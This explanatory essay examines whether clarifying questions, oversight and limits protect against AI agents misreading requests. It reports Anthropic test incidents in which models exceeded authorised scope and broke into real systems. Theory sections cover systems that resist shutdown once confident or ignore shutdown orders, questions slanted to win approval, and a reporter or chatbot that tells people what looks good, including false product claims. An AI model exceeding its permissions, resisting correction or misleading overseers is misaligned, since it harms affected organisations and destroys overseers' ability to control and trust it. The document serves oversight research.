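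Approving every step is tedious, and many people stop doing it. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company therefore advises against rules that require a person to approve every action. But interrupting only works if the user notices the mistake in time, and a permanent deletion may take less than a second.

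Plan Mode moves the decision earlier, when the user can still change the whole approach. Products can also give the agent a tool for asking the user questions, though agents in the HiL-Dynamics tests rarely used theirs.

Operators add their own instructions, and Anthropic lets them adjust or restrict many of Claude's defaults. One company could have the model confirm every booking while another tells it to proceed without asking, so the same model may ask clarifying questions at very different rates in two products. Shaikh and colleagues couldn't see Microsoft's standing instructions to Bing Chat, so they couldn't tell how much of its behaviour came from the model and how much from those instructions.

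Questions also need someone to answer them, and people seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Among agents' actions through Anthropic's developer API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### Wrong guesses that nobody noticed

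Logs record the questions an agent asked and the corrections people made, but they don't show when an agent guessed wrong and the user didn't notice.

Suppose 1,000 requests to an agent each leave something out. The agent asks about 100 of them and guesses on the other 900. It guesses right 720 times, and users notice and correct 120 of the 180 wrong guesses. The other 60 wrong guesses look the same in the log as the 720 right ones, because in each case the agent finished and nobody complained. If users then check less carefully and correct only 60 wrong guesses, corrections halve even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

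This makes falling correction rates hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled over the same period, which suggests the agent had improved. But Claude classified which tasks had succeeded, and it could have counted a misunderstanding that nobody mentioned as a success.

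RIFTS has the same weakness. If a user changed the subject or left after the first reply, the test could count the opening message as needing no clarifying question. Some of those users had what they wanted, but others may have given up or left with an answer to a different question. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask a sample of users what they had wanted and compare that with what the assistant did.

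## Can clarifying questions protect against dangerous misreadings?

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses King Midas to illustrate the old worry about machines that take requests literally. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, with disastrous results.

Understanding what people mean is no longer the main obstacle to avoiding the literal genie of the stories. If Midas asked a language model to turn everything he touched to gold, it could recognize that he needs to eat and, if it wasn't sure whether he meant to include his food, ask before changing anything. But several other things also have to go right before people can rely on a system to ask when it is unsure what they want and about to do something drastic.

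### Five links

| What must happen | How it can fail with "delete the old logs" |
|---|---|
| The model notices the doubt | It takes everything in the folder for debugging logs |
| It chooses to ask | It sees access records there and deletes them anyway |
| It asks fairly | It asks "Shall I clear the junk out of this folder?" |
| It gets a sound answer | The user says yes without knowing what the folder holds |
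| It acts on the answer | She says to keep the access records, and an hour later it deletes them with the rest |

If each of the five links holds 95% of the time and the failures are independent, all five hold 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. Raising that to 99% would require each link to hold 99.8% of the time. With each link at 95%, all five could hold as often as 95% of the time if the same difficult requests break several links at once, or 75% of the time if the failures never coincide.

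A failed step in the clarifying process doesn't always lead to harm, because the model may still guess right. If its guesses are right 80% of the time, it misreads about 4.5% of requests, compared with 20% if it never asked. That is a large improvement, but few companies would accept a 4.5% error rate for permanent deletions.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four security incidents shows how some of these links can fail. Its models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them, and they broke into real systems. No person took part in the runs, so the closest the models could come to asking a question was to stop and check.

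Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because its name nearly matched the fictional one. When Anthropic re-ran key moments, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of runs. Questions from researchers worked much better. When they asked whether it had authorisation, the model said yes 75% of the time, but when they then asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

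Researchers re-ran a Claude Mythos 5 transcript from points near the model's harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work followed. The answer to a clarifying question could lose its effect in the same way during a long task, so an agent should reread the answer just before taking the action it concerns.

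Models also need a way to end a broken task. When researchers told an unreleased research model that it could do this without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work, and the model went on to break into another organisation's machine.

Training may have contributed. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one its employees found more usable. That version's training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions and left out a set of tasks that taught appropriate limits, for example by rewarding the model only if it accepted that a task was impossible. Anthropic now thinks leaving those tasks out was a mistake. Because the two versions differed in both respects, comparing them can't show whether the penalty on questions did any harm. Anthropic thinks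 such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything.

### Assistance games

Developers could instead try to build systems whose own goals give them a reason to ask, without a separate rule telling them to. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' design, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and does better by learning more about the person's actual goal, so it has a reason to ask questions. For example, a robot learning to make coffee might ask what the button with the steam symbol is for.

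The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she considered only her own items, she would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this would learn only that she prefers paperclips, and would probably make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.04 on her own items but shows that she values the two about equally. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

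*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when the same action is best under two goals, seeing a person take it can't make an observer certain which goal she has, even if she acts perfectly rationally. For example, someone who opens a log folder may intend to archive the files or delete them, and an assistant can find out which by asking.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the same idea to a system that can act, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Let U be the value of the action to her, with switching off worth 0. The system doesn't know U, but a rational person allows the action only if U isn't negative. Waiting is therefore worth

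E[max(U, 0)]

where E is the average over the system's beliefs. If the system decides without her, the best it can get is max(E[U], 0), which is never more than the value of waiting. This is the value of information again, since her decision tells the system whether U is positive.

Suppose the system believes that an action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the system waits, the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The gain of 6 comes entirely from the harm the person prevents.

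This assumes she judges correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 7 − 13e, which still beats acting if she errs less than 46% of the time. But she has to be much more reliable if the system is more confident.

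| System's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if she never errs | Waiting is better if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a system leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the system's best choice for any combination of beliefs and human errors.

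Designers can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible, because a system with no information about what the person wants has no basis for choosing which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this uncertainty reduced usefulness more when the system had more actions to choose from.

These results apply to systems that try to maximise what a person wants while remaining unsure what that is. Current language models learn mostly from examples, ratings and tests, so the results don't predict that they will ask. *The Oversight Game* (2025) is closer to current practice. Its agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and its incentive to ask comes from its training rewards rather than built-in uncertainty about the person's goals.

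### What happens when the system is confident?

*Problem of fully updated deference* argues that uncertainty gives a system only a temporary reason to defer. A system unsure of people's goals could let people decide, but it may do better by learning all it can from them and then deciding for itself. After that, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it also has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it is still running when it has finished learning. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the essay as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both papers by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

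*The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges a related limit in its assumption that the person's decision is the system's only source of information about U. Suppose the system in the example could learn U exactly by reading her email. Disabling the switch, reading the email and then deciding would be worth 7, compared with 6.35 for waiting for her if she errs 5% of the time.

The essay also considers making the system permanently unsure about what people want. If nothing people do reveals what they want, the system has no reason to listen to them and will act on a weighted average of the goals it considers possible.

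One reply is that a system that had learned what people want would do no harm by acting on it. The essay accepts this, but argues that nobody knows how to specify a starting point from which a system would reliably learn the right goal. If the learning goes wrong, the system ends up confident and mistaken. So the disagreement is mainly about whether designers can avoid such errors, or at least give the system the right doubts about them.

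*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through an error of this kind. A system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which makes the system mistake the −50 for +54. The person can order a shutdown after the system picks the risky option, but a faulty system expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores her. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5, while the other cases together add at most 1.45.

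The faulty system is uncertain about the person's situation when it should be uncertain about the sign. Similarly, an agent may ask whether "old" means 30 days or 90 while assuming that every file in the folder is a debugging log.

Carey also considers a system with a fixed rule to obey any shutdown order. The rule makes a positive average result possible again, but it fails if the system can find a course of action that leaves nobody able to give the order. The approval steps built into some coding agents are a similar safeguard, and they are much easier to get right than the model's beliefs about everything that could matter. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions Thornley's proposal for an agent that has no preference between running longer and stopping sooner, so its acceptance of shutdown doesn't depend on uncertainty.

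### Questions that steer the answer

A system can also influence the answers it learns from. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) describes a system that learns its values from its inputs as selecting its future values. If its actions affect those inputs, it may steer which values it learns.

An agent could steer users' answers through the wording of its clarifying questions. Suppose users say yes to "Shall I clear out old files to free up space?" 90% of the time, and to "This folder also holds access records. Delete those too?" 30% of the time. If training rewards an agent for each deletion it completes with approval, it will learn to ask the vaguer question, even without any intention to deceive.

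In an assistance game, the robot gains nothing by asking a slanted question, because its reward depends on what the person wants, not what she says. Developers can't directly measure what people want, so they train models on ratings, test results and recorded answers. They could limit how much models steer users' answers by rewarding results that users still endorse after seeing the details, and by checking whether a neutral rewording of the question changes the answer.

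### Learning safely from a mentor

Other theoretical work studies agents that know little at first and can ask a mentor for help. The mentor shows what it would do in the current situation, so the agent can't influence the answer by how it words the question.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to explain why a learner needs a mentor. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Trial and error can't work because the learner can't undo a wrong choice.

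*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes a pessimistic agent. The agent considers many theories of how the world works, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches β, and picks the plan with the best worst case among them. It usually calls on a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and always does so when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

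For any event that has never happened, one of the agent's theories matches the true one except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. No observation can rule this theory out until the event happens. An agent that is pessimistic enough therefore keeps it in mind and avoids causing the event. The probability that the agent ever causes the event itself is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (starting probability of that theory)

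If the theory starts at 0.001, the agent needs β = 0.99999 to bring this limit down to 1%. At β = 0.95, the formula provides no guarantee.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. Their proofs require the true theory to be among those the agent considers. The agent needs far too much computation to run in any realistic setting, and it avoids unprecedented good events unless the mentor causes them first.

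Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a list of theories. They measure the agent by its chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe. This standard is strict, since a 0.1% risk per step leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. They prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

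Under two further assumptions, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor's approaches zero over time, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. The mentor must follow a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The second assumption fails if two folders look identical to the agent but the company has a legal duty to keep only one of them.

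Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend this to agents that must also do useful work. The agent's average shortfall per step relative to the mentor approaches zero, but the guarantee can take an extremely long time to become useful. If n features describe a situation, the bound on this shortfall after T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound reaches 1% after 10⁸ steps with one feature and 10⁴⁴ with ten. An actual agent might learn much faster than this worst case.

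All three papers compare the agent with its mentor, so their guarantees offer little protection where the mentor can't foresee an action's consequences. Having the mentor demonstrate what to do may still be safer than having them approve the agent's actions because, as Cohen and Hutter point out, a mentor might fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never carry out themselves.

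### More capable models and busier supervisors

The top HiL-Bench score rose from about 38 to 80 during 2026, which suggests that more capable models ask better questions. It is less clear whether they are safer when nobody tells them to ask. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for the older Opus 4.6 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. The rates did not fall steadily as models improved, though they are a poor guide to ordinary use because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

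The person answering the questions doesn't improve at the same pace. Vaughan (2026) cites a finding that a single developer both reviewed and committed the work in 78.9% of code changes that agents proposed on GitHub. Many projects have only one developer, so this doesn't show that supervisors are overloaded. Each week, more than 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex app manage at least three agents at once. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, describes the strain of keeping several problems in mind while worrying about what any one agent may be getting wrong, and quotes another programmer who was exhausted by 11 a.m. after running four agents.

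Suppose an agent finishes ten tasks a day and asks two questions per task, and each question takes its supervisor three minutes. Each agent then takes up an hour of her day, so eight agents fill an eight-hour workday. If better models ask half as many questions but she runs 32 agents, she would need 16 hours a day to answer them, so either the agents would wait or she would answer without looking properly.

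Waiting for her is safe but gives up the speed that made the agents attractive. If they carry on without her, a small mistake can spread quickly because agents move fast and can act across many systems, as Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns. Another model could pass on only the important questions, but her protection would then also depend on that model recognising them.

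## What if the person asked cannot foresee the consequences?

A supervisor with plenty of time can still give a bad answer if she can't tell what an action will lead to. How much it helps to ask her depends on what she is missing.

| The person's position | Example | What a question achieves |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the answer | She remembers which server the company retired | Her reply settles the matter |
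| She could work it out if she saw more | She doesn't know that the log folder also holds access records | It helps if it includes the missing fact |
| She has no settled preference | She has never weighed customers' privacy against the ability to trace old faults | It produces an answer, but the wording partly shapes that answer |
| She can't understand the outcome even when told | An agent proposes 4,000 linked changes to the company's network | It obtains permission, which is little evidence that the changes are safe |

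Nearly all the simulated users in the earlier tests knew the answers, so those tests reveal little about the other three situations.

### What nobody thinks to mention

In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a person in a wheelchair tries to save their mother from a burning building with an "Outcome Pump", a device that brings about any outcome its user specifies, by any physically possible route. It doesn't take instructions in English, so the person asks for the greatest possible distance between the mother and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the person forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

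Yudkowsky argues that the request "get my mother out" sounds safer than it is because people don't consider plans they would find appalling. They also can't list every plan to rule out, because that would mean writing down everything they value. The essay is about how much a system would have to care about, and in a note added in 2024 Yudkowsky rejects the reading that machines would fail to understand what people want.

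A clarifying question avoids part of this difficulty, because people who would never think to forbid blowing up the building would still say no if asked "Shall I blow it up?" The system still has to decide which of a plan's countless effects to mention, and it can choose well only if it already has a good idea of what matters to the person.

The Outcome Pump also has a Regret Button, and the pump steers away from futures in which the user presses it. In the thought experiment, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button. An agent trained to avoid complaints has a milder form of the same incentive, because it does well whenever nobody discovers its mistake in time to complain.

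### When the question shapes the answer

Some of Yudkowsky's examples are hard to answer even for someone who knows every consequence. Most people would accept the death of the family dog to save their mother, but few have considered whether they would give up every copy of a Bach fugue to save her.

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering a question. In one experiment, people in a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. The first gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. People chose each about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first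 bet, 87% priced the second higher. People seem to pay more attention to the amounts of money when naming a price, and to the chance of winning when choosing.

The same thing happens with public policy. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

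An agent could ask a user "Keep the logs for 30 days or a year?" and get an answer that conflicts with how much the user says the extra storage is worth. Asking both questions takes more of the user's time, but it can reveal such a conflict, in which case the agent should not treat either answer as settled.

Preferences aren't always this unstable. Slovic cites experiments in which the reversals disappeared after repeated trading with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A single clarifying question provides none of these conditions. For unfamiliar choices, he and his colleagues recommend breaking the decision into parts and weighing each openly, so that the person asking helps build a preference instead of uncovering an existing one. This also gives the asker influence. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's point that a doctor who helps form a patient's preference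 can't claim merely to be carrying it out. An agent that explains the options before asking is in a similar position.

### Choices whose value can't be known beforehand

Careful weighing may not be enough if a person can't know what an outcome would be like. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) considers someone deciding whether to have a first child by imagining life as a parent. Her 2014 book, *Transformative Experience*, extends the argument to other choices.

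Paul argues that prospective parents can't estimate the expected value of having a child by imagining what parenthood will be like. She compares them to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary can't know what seeing red is like until she sees it. Having a child may also replace a person's core preferences, so parents who later say it was worthwhile may be judging by different standards from the ones they had when they chose.

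One of several objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* involves a mystery box. Everyone enjoys looking into it, although nobody can describe the experience, so it seems rational to look without knowing what it will be like. Paul replies that such a person isn't choosing based on what the experience is like, and that an authentic choice requires people to assign the experience's value themselves.

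The objection has some force for an assistant giving advice, because other people's reports are still useful evidence. But the user may not resemble the people who gave them. In one of the encyclopedia's invented examples, 50% of people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. An assistant can ask about facts that show which group the user is in, and ask whether she is willing to take the chance, but she can't report a value she doesn't yet have.

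### When the system sees more than the person

The parent in Paul's example lacks an experience that other people can't pass on. In other cases, the person lacks an ordinary fact that only the system has.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that runs a vault containing a diamond. The AI predicts what the security camera will show after each sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences stop a thief. Others let the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera. The video looks fine either way, although the AI must have represented the tampering somehow to predict the video correctly.

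The obvious remedy is for the person to question the system, asking "Is the diamond still there?" Developers could train a component, the reporter, to answer such questions in simple situations where people know the truth. But two very different reporters would pass this training:

| Situation | Reporter that translates what the system knows | Reporter that predicts what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|
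| Thief visibly takes the diamond | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| Diamond visibly safe | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| Thief leaves a perfect fake | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

Training can't distinguish the reporters unless it includes situations that people can't label reliably. If people make mistakes in the simple situations, training even favours the reporter that copies their beliefs. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person secretly tamper with the vault and label what really happened. That would catch a reporter that imitates a casual observer, but not one that imitates an observer careful enough to spot any trick a person could devise.

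A system could write clarifying questions in the same way. If it has learned which doubts a person would have when reading a plan, it will ask about those doubts and leave out dangers that only it can predict.

Christiano and colleagues argue from the worst case, rejecting a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails. Their argument therefore doesn't show that current models behave like the second reporter. A later paper with the same main title, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), tries to find the truth without relying on the model's stated answer, by looking for patterns in its internal activations that indicate the truth. The earlier warning that probes may fail on unfamiliar tasks matters here because the dangerous cases are the unfamiliar ones.

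### What is approval worth?

The off-switch example (a 70% chance of +10 and a 30% chance of −20, so that acting without asking is worth 1) can show how much protection is lost. Suppose the person always approves a good action but wrongly approves a harmful one with probability q. Asking is then worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × q × 20 = 7 − 6q

If she always recognises the harm, asking is worth 7, as before. If she recognises it half the time, asking is worth 4. If she never does, q is 1 and asking is worth 1, the same as acting without asking her, but asking also takes up her time.

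In the vault example, q is high because the system proposes plans whose results look good. The harmful plans that reach the person are therefore mostly ones whose harm she can't see.

Asking can also be worse than not asking. If the chance of a good result is only 60%, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a cautious agent deciding alone would do nothing, which is worth 0. If it asks and treats her approval as decisive, the result is worth 6 − 8q. This is negative when q is above 75%, because her uninformed approval too often overrides a sound reason to stop.

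### When neither side has thought of it

In the cases so far, the system has represented the harm. Suppose instead that the debugging logs are the only evidence that could clear the company in a lawsuit nobody expects. The agent won't mention the lawsuit, and if it asks "Is there anything here you need to keep?", the user will honestly say no.

A system may still be able to recognise that a case is unfamiliar. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls this inductive ambiguity identification. The system detects when past examples don't settle a new case, and asks only then. The paper retells a parable in which the US army trains a program to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It does well, but researchers then find that the Soviet tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the American ones under cloud, so the program had learned to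 judge brightness. It should have detected that its examples included no Soviet tanks under cloud, and asked about one.

One method, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, keeps every rule that fits the examples so far and acts only when they all lead to the same action. Suppose a user has told an agent to delete old debugging logs from a retired server and to keep recent access records on a live one. Three simple rules fit both examples: delete whatever is old, delete debugging logs, or delete whatever is on a retired server.

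| New file | "Old" | "Debugging" | "Retired server" | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old debugging log, retired server | Delete | Delete | Delete | Deletes it |
| Old access record, retired server | Delete | Keep | Delete | Asks |
| Recent debugging log, live server | Keep | Delete | Keep | Asks |
| Recent access record, live server | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keeps it |

Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so the agent needs at most two questions to choose among the three. It makes no mistakes as long as the right rule was on its list and the user answers correctly.

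This approach can fail when the right rule is not on the list. If the right rule is "delete old debugging logs unless a lawsuit might need them", all three listed rules give the same answer for the first row, and the agent deletes the evidence without asking. Taylor and colleagues say that an ideal learner would notice when none of its rules describes the world well. In the version of KWIK they cite for this problem, the number of answers needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for simple rules. Efficient methods exist only for sets of rules too small or simple to cover the range of things people care about.

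### Showing people the outcome

If a person can't picture the consequences, the system could simulate them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this while training a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer, played by a language model, could not. One copy of the chatbot learned from ratings the customer gave straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given after a simulated purchase had revealed whether the product met the customer's needs.

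In a later study, 200 people each used one of the two chatbots. They rated it once after deciding whether to buy, and again after learning whether the product met their requirement. The value of a decision was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
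| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the two chatbots apart until they learned the outcome. The first had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. This is strong evidence that immediate approval can be a poor guide and that training on outcomes helps. It is weaker evidence for showing previews to users, because these people saw the outcome only after they had decided.

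The simulation was also unusually trustworthy because it revealed one plain fact and the chatbot's sales talk couldn't affect it. But a system that picks plans by how good their previews look has the same problem as the vault, where the best-looking preview may come from a plan that fools the camera. Liang and colleagues also note that a simple simulation may miss long chains of cause and effect. And a person who sees that something is wrong may not say what it is, as happened with many of the human operators in the Ask2Decide study.

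### Adding a critic

A system could explain its plan instead. Taylor and colleagues discuss a proposal for systems to submit a report with each action, such as a list of the works that a machine-written story borrows from. The list can expose plagiarism, but designers have to know which kinds of wrongdoing a report should cover.

An explanation from a single source can also mislead. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with the help of an AI adviser. The accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the adviser argued against their initial beliefs. Debate between two AI systems led to better judgments than a single adviser did.

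*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 10 little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims, and people judged which was true before and after reading the exchange. Across all conditions, the study had 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic.

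| Form of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate results were statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may be a return towards chance. Afterwards, the gap between the debate and single-adviser groups was about 9 points. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, a 9-point gap could easily be luck.

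Even if the whole gain is real, people were still wrong 42% of the time. If the person in the approval example made errors at that rate in both directions, asking her would be worth about 1.5, barely more than the 1 for acting without asking. At the weighted vote's error rate, asking her would be worth 2.5. These comparisons are rough because picking the true claim is a different task from approving a plan. Discussion among the judges after the debate produced no further gain.

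Confidence ratings were more useful. In a pooled sample, people were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An agent could act only on confident approvals and wait when approval was less confident, but it would wait often because fewer than three in ten judgments met that threshold.

Another model isn't a dependable substitute for the person. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain such mixed results. With AI judges on code and logic tasks, a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single independent critique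 gave most of the benefit of a full debate.

That suggests that before an agent changes a company's network, a second, capable model should look for problems, and the agent should include that model's objections in its question. This helps only if the second model can detect the harm. Christiano and colleagues argue that even an ideal debate wouldn't solve the vault problem in the worst case, so critics are most promising when a person could recognise the danger once it was pointed out.

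### Small steps

An agent can also act on a small scale and watch what happens. Suppose it splits the action in the approval example into ten equal parts, each worth +1 if the action is good and −2 if it is harmful. The person can't foresee the harm, but she notices it after three parts and stops the agent. The loss is 6 instead of 20, so the plan has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 5.2, compared with 1 for asking her beforehand.

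This works without foresight, but only if the harm appears early and grows gradually. If the harm appears only after the tenth part, the plan is worth 1 again.

A series of small steps can also lead to an outcome the person never agreed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a relationship that begins with a smile, then coffee, then dinner. No single step transforms anyone, but decades later the couple's preferences and plans have changed in ways they couldn't have imagined. Similarly, someone who lets an assistant take over a little more of her work each month might approve every change without ever considering their combined effect. The assistant can reduce this risk by sometimes asking her about the total change since the start, while she still remembers what she wanted then.

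### Limits that need no foresight

Developers can also restrict what a system may do, regardless of what anyone expects to happen. Taylor and colleagues describe two research areas with this aim, both of which were open problems when they wrote. Impact measures would give a system a reason to reach its goal with few side effects, and conservative concepts would keep it to typical examples of what people asked for. Someone who wants her mother out of a building would then get an ordinary rescue rather than a gas explosion. Simpler limits are available now, such as denying an agent permission to delete anything permanently.

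A limit also blocks good actions. The table compares a limit with asking when the chance of gaining 10 stays at 70% but the size of the harm varies.

| Loss if the action is harmful | Act without asking | Ask, and she misses 25% of harms | Ask, and she misses all harms | Block the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | −8 | 3.25 | −8 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −293 | −68 | −293 | 0 |

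Blocking the action is the worst choice when the possible loss is 20 but the best when it is 1,000, because then even a person who catches three out of four harms isn't reliable enough. Blocking therefore suits actions with a small chance of enormous harm, which people also have the least experience judging.

The choice of limit matters too. A ban on explosions excluded only one result, so the Outcome Pump could still drop the mother from a window. A limit on what the system can touch also covers harms that nobody has listed. An agent without permission to delete files permanently can't destroy the evidence for a lawsuit that nobody has anticipated. But it also can't free the disk space, so someone will eventually ask for an exception, and whoever grants it may not be able to foresee the consequences.
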